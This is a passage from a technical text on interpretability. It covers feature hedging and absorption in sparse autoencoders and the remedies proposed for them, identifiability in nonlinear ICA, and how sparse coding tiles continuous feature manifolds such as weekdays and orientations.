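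*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies dictionaries that are too small. If a feature B has no atom, an atom that mixes in some of B can still reduce the reconstruction error. They call this hedging.

We can calculate its size in the nested example. With a single atom and no penalty, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of

E[xxᵀ] = [0.4 0.1; 0.1 0.1]

in the coordinates A and B. This eigenvector is proportional to A + 0.30B, which is 17 degrees away from A. It reduces the average squared error from 0.10 to 0.07. If B is present in most of A's occurrences, with 10% of the data containing A alone and 30% containing both, the best direction is A + 0.85B. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these two cases and found that the minimum lay between A and A + B in both, with or without an L1 penalty.

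They also trained single-atom SAEs on two features and varied how the features co-occurred:

- When the features were independent, the atom was correct, but the bias term picked up the missing feature at a strength equal to its frequency, 0.2.
- When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of its occurrences, the atom contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. The eigenvector calculation, which ignores bias terms, gives 0.24.
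- When the second feature was merely more likely in the presence of the first, hedging occurred with an L1 weight of 0.001 but not with 0.1.
- When it was less likely in the presence of the first, the atom contained a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty did not help.

With one atom per feature, the SAE recovered both features correctly in the last two cases. Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging, because it leaves more features without an atom.

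The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new atoms and trained it on another 250 million. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that lacked their own atoms, they should change along the directions of the new atoms. The researchers subtracted the change expected along 64 random directions, and compared the result with a copy of the SAE that had the same extra training but no new atoms. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with 128 to 65,536 atoms, the measure was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, but it didn't reach zero even for the widest SAE.

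In one case, the new atom responded to style sheets, and the old atom that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. This fits the idea that the old atom had mixed in a more specific feature. The general measure is weaker evidence because it records the size of the change along the new atoms but not its sign, so an old atom that gained some of the new direction would count as much as one that lost it.

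### The wrong number of active atoms

In a TopK SAE, the analyst fixes the number of active atoms, k, instead of a penalty weight, and any single choice of k may be wrong. Suppose that features A and B each occur alone in 20% of the data and together in 10%, and that the dictionary has the right number of atoms, two.

With k = 1, the true atoms leave half of every combined point unexplained, and the average squared error is 0.10. If we tilt the atom for A towards B by 22.5 degrees and also use it for the combined points, the error falls to 0.059. So when k is too low, the SAE mixes features that occur together.

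With k = 2, the true atoms reconstruct everything, but any other two non-parallel atoms in the plane also do if coefficients can be negative. If coefficients can't be negative, A and B must also lie between the two atoms. The true features therefore score no better on the objective than these alternatives. Non-zero inputs contain 1.2 features on average, which neither k = 1 nor k = 2 matches. A BatchTopK SAE could match it because it fixes only the average number of active atoms across a batch of inputs.

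Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso describe both kinds of error in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) and conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active atoms. The number of active atoms also had a strong effect in Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments. SAEs with few active atoms tended to have letter atoms that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With many active atoms, they missed fewer words but often fired on wrong ones. The best balance was about 25 to 50 active atoms in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the researchers warn against treating these values as optimal because results differed between letters.

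### Remedies and their assumptions

Since the usual objective is lower for the wrong dictionary, better optimisation won't help. The proposed remedies change the objective or the data. In the nested example, some other quantities do favour the true atoms:

| Quantity | Atoms along A and B | Atoms along A and A + B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active atoms | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average L1 cost | 0.5 | 0.44 |
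| Squared error using only the first atom's output | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cosine similarity of the two atoms | 0 | 0.71 |

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the third row. They order the atoms and require the first few to reconstruct the data on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the atom for A is inactive when B is present, the smallest group has a larger error. This discourages absorption, but the method assumes that general features belong in the early groups and that the analyst has chosen suitable group sizes.

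It also makes hedging worse, because each early group is in effect a very narrow SAE. In the nested example, a first atom that tilts 17 degrees towards B has an error of 0.07, compared with 0.1 for the correct atom. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the early groups less weight, so the two distortions would partly cancel. In an artificial dataset with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

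They then trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms in five nested groups on Gemma-2-2b, using ten random seeds for each setting. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each step towards a smaller group kept absorption low and gave better results than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on three measures: classification from a few atoms, feature splitting, and a test of whether removing selected atoms affects only the intended concept. Higher weights did better on a related test, which removes a misleading correlation from a classifier, and they could not explain why the two tests differed. They also showed that one weight per group can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

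An orthogonality penalty, as in the 2025 method OrtSAE, uses the last row of the table by raising the loss when atoms are similar. It would also help in the example where k = 2 was too high. If coefficients can't be negative and the atoms must be perpendicular, the only pair that reconstructs all the data is A and B. The penalty relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If they are 60 degrees apart, perpendicular atoms that reconstruct the same data must miss them by a total of 30 degrees. The penalty also can't prevent hedging by a single atom, which has no other atom to be perpendicular to.

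Tree SAEs explicitly build in the hierarchy. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026, *Tree SAE*) note that earlier methods identified parent and child atoms by checking that the child fires only when the parent does. They add a condition on how the two atoms reconstruct the data together. Their SAEs were significantly better than existing ones at learning hierarchical pairs and competitive on several standard benchmarks. The approach assumes that the relevant features form a tree, which needn't be true of features that merely tend to co-occur.

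Masked training changes the data instead. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026, *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before feeding it to the language model, to break up habitual combinations. They applied this to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 atoms. The table gives their absorption score, where higher values mean less absorption.

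| Average number of active atoms | Pythia-160M, normal | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, normal | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking improved the score in every Pythia setting and in the two sparser Gemma settings, but made it slightly worse in the other two Gemma settings. With 20 active atoms, it also improved classification on data unlike the training data, by 1.5 percentage points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma. Masking half of the tokens raised the Pythia absorption score further, to 89.6, but reduced the share of activation variance that the SAE explained from 72.2% without masking to 69.5%.

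The method assumes that features co-occur because of the surrounding text. That may be true of two topics that often appear in the same article, but not of "short" and "starts with S", since masking the neighbouring words doesn't change how a word is spelled.

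## Nonlinear mixing: when a linear answer is nearly right and when it is arbitrary

An overloaded microphone breaks the ICA model even if the people in the room speak independently, because the recordings are then a nonlinear function of the voices, x = f(s). Replacing the unmixing matrix with a flexible nonlinear function and training it until its outputs are independent can't recover the voices without further assumptions, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; fuller version 1999). If f can be any smooth invertible function, infinitely many nonlinear unmixings give independent outputs, and in general those outputs still mix the sources. A linear method can't reach most of these false solutions, and its answer is often close to the truth when the nonlinearity is weak or when many sensors record the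 same sources.

### Darmois's construction

The statistician Georges Darmois found a simple way to construct false solutions in 1952, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) recounts. Take the first measurement x₁ as the first output. For the second output, calculate

z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

which is the rank of x₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, among all cases with the same x₁. Whatever the value of x₁, z is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, z) also determines x₂, so no information is lost.

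In the two-microphone example, x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂, with uniform sources. When x₁ is 0, x₂ is uniform between about −2.3 and 2.3, and this range narrows to a single value when x₁ is at either extreme. The output z is the position of x₂ within the range that x₁ allows. The outputs x₁ and z are exactly independent, but x₁ is the recording from one microphone, with both voices in it. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any measured variable can count as an independent component if independence is the only criterion. The same construction works from any smooth function of x₁ and x₂ that can serve as a first coordinate, so there are infinitely many solutions.

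Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that the outputs are independent even if the original sources were not. For example, data spread evenly over a triangle have no independent linear coordinates, but the height of a point above the base is independent of its relative position between the left and right edges at that height. Finding independent linear outputs is informative because most distributions don't have any. But every distribution with a density has independent nonlinear outputs, so finding some is no evidence about whether independent sources exist.

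### Rotating each circle by a different angle

If s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussian variables of unit variance, their joint density is constant on each circle around the centre. Rotating every point around the centre by an angle that depends only on its distance r from the centre maps each circle onto itself, so the distribution doesn't change. The new coordinates are therefore also independent Gaussian variables. If the angle rises smoothly from 0 at the centre to 90 degrees at r = 2, the first new coordinate is close to s₁ near the centre but depends only on s₂ at r = 2.

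Linear ICA can't separate Gaussian sources either, but its ambiguity is a single unknown angle, whereas the ambiguity here is an unknown function of r and isn't limited to Gaussian sources. Gresele and colleagues describe a version for any smooth source densities, which replaces each source value with the Gaussian value of the same rank, rotates the results, and converts them back to the original distributions. With two uniform sources and a 45-degree rotation, the outputs are exactly uniform and independent of each other, yet each has a correlation of 0.69 with each source.

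A linear 45-degree rotation would make each output closer to Gaussian, which ICA could detect, but the nonlinear version would not. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes more generally that non-Gaussianity doesn't help in the nonlinear case, because a function applied to one source at a time can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian one. Such functions are harmless in themselves, since the cube of a voice signal still contains only that voice. Researchers therefore normally consider nonlinear ICA successful if each output is an invertible function of one source.

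### A slightly nonlinear mixture

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, ask what linear ICA returns when the mixing is almost linear:

x = As + ηh(s)

Here A is an invertible matrix, h is a nonlinear function of limited size and η is a small number. By definition, h has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every source, so A includes any part of the nonlinearity that a linear regression on the sources could predict.

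Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The sources are independent, with mean zero and unit variance.
- The contrast is an even, smooth function G that grows no faster than some power of its argument. Kurtosis and log-cosh both qualify.
- The sources and h have finite moments of a sufficiently high order, which is four for kurtosis.
- For every source, α = E[s g(s) − g′(s)] is not zero, where g is the derivative of G.

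Up to sign, α is the same quantity that determines whether the true sources are a maximum or a minimum of the likelihood when the guessed density is wrong. For kurtosis, α is four times the source's excess kurtosis.

If η is small enough, the contrast has a local maximum or minimum close to the correct direction for each source, with an error of order η. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure how well the outputs match the sources by pairing them to maximize the average absolute correlation. This average is at least 1 − Cη², where the constant C depends on A, the sources and the contrast. The loss is at most of order η², rather than η, because small uncorrelated errors hardly affect a correlation. For example, an uncorrelated error a tenth as large as the source lowers the correlation only to 0.995.

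We can follow the main idea of the proof with two sources and A equal to the identity. Start with the output s₁ and mix in a small amount ε of the second coordinate. The average contrast is then approximately

constant − ½αε² + ηvε

where v = E[g(s₁)h₂(s)] + E[g′(s₁)s₂h₁(s)]. In a linear mixture the last term is missing, and the peak (or trough, if α is negative) is at ε = 0. The nonlinearity tilts the curve and moves the peak to ε = ηv/α. Most of the proof consists of showing that the neglected terms move it by at most a further amount of order η². The formula also shows which sources are most at risk. If a source looks almost Gaussian to the contrast, α is close to zero, the peak is nearly flat, and even a slight tilt moves it a long way.

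Buchholz and Schölkopf tested the theory on five Laplace sources with a cubic nonlinearity and a million samples. For η between 0.01 and 0.1, FastICA's errors grew roughly as predicted. Above about 0.1, the errors were so large that they no longer depended on η. They started FastICA from the correct directions, which avoided other local optima that the theorem does not rule out.

### Adding the square of one source to another

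A two-source example shows what a linear method can and can't undo. Let

x₁ = s₁
x₂ = s₂ + c(s₁² − E[s₁²])

where both sources are independent, symmetric around zero and of unit variance. The nonlinearity bends the cloud of data points into an arch, or a valley if c is positive. Since s₁ is symmetric, it is uncorrelated with its own square, so x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and A is the identity.

To recover s₂, we would have to subtract c(s₁² − 1) from x₂, but no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ does this. The best linear estimate of s₂ is x₂ itself. Its correlation with s₂ is

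1/√(1 + c²(E[s₁⁴] − 1))

| c | Correlation of x₂ with s₂, uniform s₁ | Correlation of x₂ with s₂, Laplace s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 0.966 | 0.830 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.408 |

Reversing the sign of x₁ doesn't change the distribution, so the tilt v is zero and the axes are stationary directions of any even contrast. If both sources are uniform, maximising the sum of squared kurtoses returns x₁ and x₂ for every c. The first output is exactly s₁, and the second is as close to s₂ as a linear method can get. The outputs are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because the mean of x₂ changes with x₁.

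With two Laplace sources, the same algorithm returns x₁ and x₂ while c is below about 0.12. Laplace sources occasionally take extreme values, and an extreme value of s₁ produces an extreme value of x₂ at the same moment, which makes the cross-cumulant large. Once c passes 0.12, the sum of squared kurtoses is higher along the diagonals, and the solution jumps by 45 degrees. At that point x₂ still correlates at 0.97 with s₂, but each ICA output correlates at only about 0.7 with each source. Above about 0.54, the kurtosis of x₂ is so high that the algorithm returns x₁ and x₂ again, but by then the correlation between x₂ and s₂ has fallen to 0.64. "Small enough" can therefore be a strict condition when the sources have heavy tails. The log-cosh contrast would probably tolerate a larger c, because it gives less weight to extreme values.

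If s₁ is skewed, some of the contamination is linear. For an exponential source shifted to have mean zero, s₁² − 1 equals 2s₁ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with s₁, and each part has half the variance. ICA can treat the 2s₁ part as ordinary mixing and undo it. The remainder stays in the second output and also disturbs the first. With kurtosis as the contrast, v/α is 4, so the peak near s₁ tilts by about 4c radians, or about 5 degrees at c = 0.02.

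### A measurement that carries the square separately

If a third sensor measures the nonlinear term by itself, x₃ = s₁² − 1, then x₂ − cx₃ is exactly s₂, so a linear method can undo the nonlinearity.

But there are now three measurements and only two sources. For uniform sources, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along s₁, −1.2 along s₂ and −0.86 along the standardised square of s₁. An ICA algorithm that extracts the direction with the largest absolute kurtosis at each step returns exactly these three components. An analyst who counted components would conclude that the data had three sources, even though the third component is a function of s₁.

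The usual reliability checks would not reveal the mistake. Hyvärinen recommends testing whether a component reappears in separate datasets, because one that does probably corresponds to something real. The square of s₁ would reappear every time, and it does describe a real property of the data, but it isn't another source. A scatterplot of the first and third components would show the problem, because the points lie on a parabola.

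The outputs may also be harder to recognise than s₁ and its square. If s₁ is Gaussian, these two components lie on a parabola, and the sum of squared kurtoses is higher along the diagonals than along the components themselves. An algorithm that maximises that sum would mix s₁ with its own square. In general, linear ICA cannot detect that two directions in the data come from the same source, as the sine and cosine of an angle do.

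### Many sensors, many sources

Linear methods can also work when every sensor is strongly nonlinear. Isomura and Toyoizumi (2018), in *On the achievability of blind source separation for high-dimensional nonlinear source mixtures*, study data of the form

x = B f(As + a)

Each row of A forms a random mixture of the sources, a adds small random offsets, f is a nonlinear function applied to every mixture, and B mixes the results. In one of their simulations f is the sign function, so each intermediate feature records only whether its mixture is positive or negative. They apply principal component analysis (PCA), keeping as many components as there are sources, and then run linear ICA on those components.

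This works because we can split each nonlinear feature into a weighted sum of the sources and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. With N sources, the linear parts of all the features lie in the same N directions, so their variance accumulates in those directions as features are added. The remainders are almost uncorrelated between features, so their variance spreads over many more directions. With many sources and far more sensors than sources, the N strongest principal components contain nearly all of the linear part and little else, which leaves only a rotation for ICA to find.

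For sign functions and a random Gaussian B, their error formula reduces to

mean squared error ≈ (π − 2)N/M + 1/(2N)

where M is the number of sensors and each source has unit variance. With 100 sources and 1,000 sensors, the error is about 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.95 between each output and its source. With 10,000 sensors, the correlation is 0.99. Adding sensors reduces only the first term, and in the simulations the error stopped falling at around N² sensors.

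The second term arises because the strongest directions in the remainder have roughly 1/N as much variance as the linear part. With few sources this fraction may not be small, and nonlinear functions of the sources can then appear as separate strong components, as the square did above. Even with many sources, an analyst who keeps too many principal components might also find such nonlinear functions as components.

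The proof assumes that the sources are symmetric and identically distributed, that f is odd (f(−y) = −f(y)), and that B doesn't suppress some directions much more than others. In the simulations, the method also worked with the ReLU, which isn't odd. But the features need a linear part. If every feature were the square of a mixture of symmetric sources, without an offset, no linear output would be correlated with any source. The strongest assumption is that the first layer of mixing is random. Real sensors may respond to their surroundings in much more structured ways, so having many of them doesn't guarantee a good linear answer.

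### Maps that preserve small distances

A map can be far from linear overall and still preserve distances at small scales, in which case it is called a local isometry. For example, rolling up a sheet of paper changes the three-dimensional distances between far-apart points but doesn't stretch the paper anywhere. If the two sources are a point's horizontal and vertical positions on the flat sheet, linear ICA on the three-dimensional coordinates will generally fail to recover them. One would first have to unroll the sheet.

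Two unrolled versions of the same sheet can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection, because a local isometry between regions of the same dimension is always a rigid motion. Linear ICA can then find the rotation if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. Horan, Richardson and Weiss used this argument in 2021 to prove that nonlinear ICA is identifiable for local isometries. The radius-dependent rotation is not a counterexample because it is not a local isometry. It turns neighbouring circles by different angles, which shears the region between them.

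Buchholz and Schölkopf extend the result to maps that stretch the data slightly. They measure the deviation Θ by comparing the derivative of the map, and of its inverse, with the nearest rotation at each point and averaging the difference. Their proof uses a theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials: if the derivative of a map between spaces of the same dimension is close to a rotation at every point, possibly a different one at each, then the whole map must be close to a single rotation plus a shift. The rotation can't drift gradually across the region because this would require stretching.

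We first choose the unmixing that explains the data with as little stretching as possible, which gives a rotated copy of the sources with an error proportional to Θ. The perturbed linear theorem then applies, and the average correlation with the true sources is at least 1 − CΘ² for small Θ. This requires the sources to have bounded, connected ranges and a density with positive upper and lower bounds.

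This guarantee is about what the data determine and doesn't provide a practical algorithm. Finding the least-stretching unmixing is a difficult optimisation problem, and the proof assumes we know the data distribution exactly. But near-isometry may be common in high dimensions. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that a suitably scaled smooth random function from d to D dimensions has an expected squared distance of at most (d² + d)/D from a local isometry at each point. For 10 sources and 10,000 measurements, the bound is 0.011.

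### Theoretical identifiability that finite data can't use

Other identifiability theorems restrict f to piecewise-linear functions or polynomials. Buchholz and Schölkopf argue that these results can be useless in practice, because functions of either kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. For example, the radius-dependent rotation is a false solution that the theorem excludes because it isn't piecewise linear, but a piecewise-linear function with enough pieces is almost identical to it. The theorem is still correct, but with a finite sample we can't tell whether the data came from the true map or from an allowed map that closely approximates a false one.

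They demonstrated this with two Gaussian sources. An existing theorem guarantees that if the sources are Gaussian and the map is piecewise linear, the data determine the sources up to a linear transformation. They trained neural networks with ReLU units, which compute piecewise-linear functions, to imitate a rotation and its inverse. The rotation angle depends on distance from the centre, reaching about 105 degrees at a distance of 0.7 and staying at zero beyond a distance of 1. They used the trained network as the true f and generated data from it.

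Next they trained a variational autoencoder on these data. This kind of network encodes each data point as a distribution over a few hidden variables and reconstructs the point from a sample of them. They initialised the decoder with f and the encoder with the inverse of f, so training started from the correct answer. The autoencoder still moved away from it and ended at a simple rotation of the data. The data looked almost exactly Gaussian, and training favoured the simpler explanation. This single two-dimensional example doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice, but it does show that a model can leave the true solution during training even when that solution is identifiable in theory.

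*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) proves that the sources are identifiable, up to order, sign and shifts, under two conditions. Both f and its inverse must be real analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every point, and the source density must have a kink, like the Laplace density at its peak. An analytic map can't create a kink or smooth one out, so any alternative set of sources must have its kinks in the same places, and this forces each alternative source to match one of the originals. In experiments with photographs of faces, a network recovered several interpretable factors. But the paper concedes a related limitation. Analytic functions can also approximate false solutions on bounded regions, so some sources with bounded ranges are identifiable in theory but not in practice.

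### Extra information that restores identifiability

One remedy is to restrict f. Besides isometries, Manring and Huang list conformal maps, which preserve angles, and maps in which each source affects only some of the measurements. Gresele and colleagues propose requiring the effects of different sources on the measurements to be perpendicular at every point. This excludes many false solutions, but Forré notes that it is not known to give full identifiability by itself. Another remedy is to use the order of the samples, since Darmois's construction treats them as independent draws and ignores how the sources change over time. A third is to record an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or an experimental condition, that changes the sources' distributions. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), sufficiently varied changes make the sources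 identifiable up to their order and an invertible function of each. These assumptions may also be false. In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study a different assumption, that separate blocks of measurements are independent once the hidden variables are known. When it does not hold, they can still bound the error in recovering the hidden variables as a group, but they leave approximate recovery of individual variables to future work.

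## Continuous feature manifolds

Some features, such as angles, dates and colours, vary continuously but take up several dimensions of the data. As such a feature varies, the data point moves along a curve or surface called the feature manifold. ICA and sparse coding describe the manifold with straight directions, which often depend more on the sampling or the size of the dictionary than on the feature itself. Linear ICA also can't group the dimensions that belong to one feature, such as the sine and cosine of an angle.

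A quantity whose manifold is a straight line is easy to handle because one direction describes it. If the line bends, ICA tends to return a second component that is a function of the first, as it did for a source and its square. Circles are harder because all directions in the plane of a circle are equivalent.

### ICA on circles and weekdays

Suppose an angle θ is uniform and the data are (cos θ, sin θ). Projecting them onto the direction at angle φ gives cos(θ − φ), which has variance 1/2 and fourth moment 3/8 for every φ. The standardised fourth moment is therefore 1.5, and the excess kurtosis −1.5, in every direction. No other contrast can distinguish the directions either, because projections of spherical data have the same distribution in every direction.

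Seven equally likely weekdays at the corners of a regular heptagon give the same kurtosis, even though a heptagon is less symmetric than a circle. The fourth power of a cosine is

cos⁴ a = 3/8 + (1/2) cos 2a + (1/8) cos 4a

and both cosine terms on the right average to zero over seven evenly spaced angles. The log-cosh contrast does vary slightly with the direction, but the pattern repeats every 26 degrees, which leaves seven equally good axes.

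The square, as in the four-point dataset, is the only regular polygon for which kurtosis varies with the direction of projection. If a model placed the four seasons at the corners of a square, maximising squared kurtosis would return two components, neither of which corresponds to a single season. One would separate spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other would separate summer and autumn from winter and spring.

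Real data are never perfectly even, and the unevenness determines which axes ICA returns. Suppose Monday is twice as common as each of the other days. After centring and whitening, the sum of the two squared kurtoses is 4.34 with the axes 45 degrees to either side of Monday, and 3.96 with one axis pointing at Monday. With unlimited data, ICA would reliably return the first pair. An analyst who checked these components on new text would find them again, even though they depend on how often people write about Mondays.

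### Harmonics and localised bumps

Many feature manifolds bend through more than two dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, studied one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with neurons that respond to curved lines at particular orientations. As they turned a curve through 360 degrees, the part of the activations that represents it traced a closed loop. The first harmonic of this loop, (cos θ, sin θ), carried 59% of the variance, the second, (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), carried 18%, and the third carried 12%. In a control with only the first harmonic plus random noise, each higher harmonic carried about 0.04%, so noise can't explain the higher harmonics in InceptionV1.

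Whitening gives every harmonic the same variance, so ICA treats the small ripples as seriously as the main circle. With K harmonics, consider the projection

y = cos(θ − φ) + cos 2(θ − φ) + … + cos K(θ − φ)

All the terms peak at θ = φ and largely cancel elsewhere, so y is a bump that responds mainly to angles near φ.

| Number of harmonics K | Standardised fourth moment of the bump | Excess kurtosis |
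|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 2.90 |

For large K, the bump's fourth moment grows roughly as 4K/3, while a single harmonic has a fourth moment of 1.5 at any frequency. With two harmonics, squared excess kurtosis is still highest for the single harmonics. With three, a flat-topped projection that is positive on one half of the circle and negative on the other has an excess kurtosis of about −1.78, which gives it a higher squared value than either the single harmonics or the bump. With five or more, the bump has a higher squared value than any light-tailed projection, because excess kurtosis is never below −2.

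ICA can therefore return components that each respond to a narrow range of orientations, much like the neurons in InceptionV1. But the bump has the same fourth moment for every φ, so its position is arbitrary unless the sampling is uneven. ICA also cannot return a full set of 2K + 1 evenly spaced bumps, because any two of them have a cosine of −1/(2K), whereas ICA on whitened data returns at most 2K directions, all perpendicular. For K = 1, the bumps are the three corner directions of the equilateral triangle, which ICA could not represent symmetrically.

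### Tiling a circle with atoms

Sparse coding doesn't need perpendicular atoms, so it can place as many as it likes around the circle. Suppose that n unit atoms are evenly spaced on a unit circle and only one may be active, with a non-negative coefficient. A point at an angle δ from its nearest atom gets the coefficient cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. Each atom serves angles from −π/n to π/n, and averaging over this range gives a mean squared error of

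1/2 − sin(2π/n)/(4π/n)

This error is approximately π²/(3n²) for large n, so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a quarter. Covering a feature manifold with atoms that each respond to one stretch of it is called tiling.

If two atoms can be active at once, four atoms pointing along the positive and negative axes reconstruct the circle exactly. Adding more atoms can't reduce the error, but it still reduces the L1 penalty. With n evenly spaced atoms, and each point coded by the two atoms nearest to it, the average L1 norm of the code is tan(π/n)/(π/n), which falls towards 1 as n grows.

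| Number of atoms | Mean squared error, one active | Average L1 norm, two active, exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

An L0 penalty also favours tiling. Exact reconstruction with the four axis atoms uses two atoms at almost every point, so its loss is 2λ. A tiling uses one atom per point, so its loss is λ plus the reconstruction error, and a fine enough tiling has the lower loss for any positive λ. With λ = 0.02, sixteen atoms give a loss of about 0.033, compared with 0.04 for exact reconstruction. Adding another atom always lowers the loss a little, so the circle has no natural dictionary size.

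If the data contain only the seven corners of a heptagon, seven atoms with one active at a time reconstruct them exactly, and an eighth atom would not improve the reconstruction. Sparse coding can therefore give a sensible answer for seven separate weekdays even where ICA can't, but this depends on whether the model also uses the points between the corners.

### Tiling as an optimum

Neuroscientists had studied tiling long before sparse autoencoders existed. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires only when the animal is in one small area, and many such cells together cover the room. Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, asked which objective would produce this arrangement. They required a network's outputs to be non-negative and to preserve the similarity of its inputs. Pairs of inputs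 whose similarity exceeds a threshold should produce similar outputs, and other pairs should activate different neurons.

For inputs on a circle, they derived responses of the form

u(θ) = A[cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ]₊

where the subscript + sets negative values to zero. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle φ and falls silent more than ψ away from it. The similarity threshold determines ψ, so the width of a tile comes from the objective and not from the circle.

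The derivation shows only that these responses satisfy a necessary condition for an optimum when the inputs fill the circle continuously. Sengupta and colleagues confirmed the shape numerically for finite samples and found similar solutions for a sphere and for three-dimensional rotations. They also proved that if the data's symmetries can map any point to any other, some optimal solution consists entirely of shifted copies of one response. Shifting all the copies together gives another equally good solution.

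Localised, tiling responses don't seem to require exact symmetry. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) also obtained them in simulations on a ring with unevenly spaced samples. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) compares such solutions to soft clustering, in which a point can belong partly to several clusters. On this reading, a tile is a cluster in data without gaps, so its boundaries need not mark any change in the feature.

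### When tiling uses up the dictionary

Every atom that refines a tiling is unavailable for some other feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as an allocation problem. They assume that each atom serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

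where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of atoms it receives, and Lᵢ is its loss with that many atoms.

If every feature were a single direction, an SAE with N atoms would represent the N most common features, using one atom for each. Suppose instead that features are manifolds that many atoms can tile, and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n atoms tile it. Suppose also that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). If β is larger than α, adding atoms to a tiled feature soon reduces the loss less than representing a new feature would, and the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many atoms find only about five times as many features.

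A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on two unknown numbers. Michaud and colleagues measured β by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. For the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms. But when the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two atoms per dimension. The SAE had learned one atom for each direction along each axis, as in the four-atom solution for the circle.

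The encoder is a likely reason. On a unit circle, an atom that computes ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.9) fires only within 26 degrees of φ. At radius 2 the same atom fires within 63 degrees, and below radius 0.9 it never fires. With a fixed threshold, the width of the arc therefore depends on the radius. The researchers tested ReLU encoders and JumpReLU encoders, which set values below a learned threshold to zero. Scaling the input doesn't change which atoms have the largest values, so a TopK encoder might keep tiling where the other two stop.

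The best argument that manifolds do not waste most of an SAE's atoms is that features in real networks probably vary in strength. The estimates of α provide little evidence either way. Michaud and colleagues infer values of about 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing rates of atoms in two Gemma Scope SAEs, but the rates they measured fall with rank as powers of −0.57 and −0.74, which would make α negative by their own formula.

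Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded atoms directly. If thousands of atoms tiled one low-dimensional manifold, each would have a close neighbour. In Gemma Scope SAEs, few atoms did. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they inspected, those neighbours never fired. Many more atoms had close neighbours in an SAE trained on InceptionV1, though some of these may be duplicates. They leave the question open.

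### Circular features in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used tiling to find manifolds. If an SAE covers a circle with many atoms, neighbouring atoms have similar directions, so clustering the atoms by cosine similarity should put them in one group. They clustered the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. In the reconstructions from both models, the days of the week formed a circle in the correct order, as did the months of the year.

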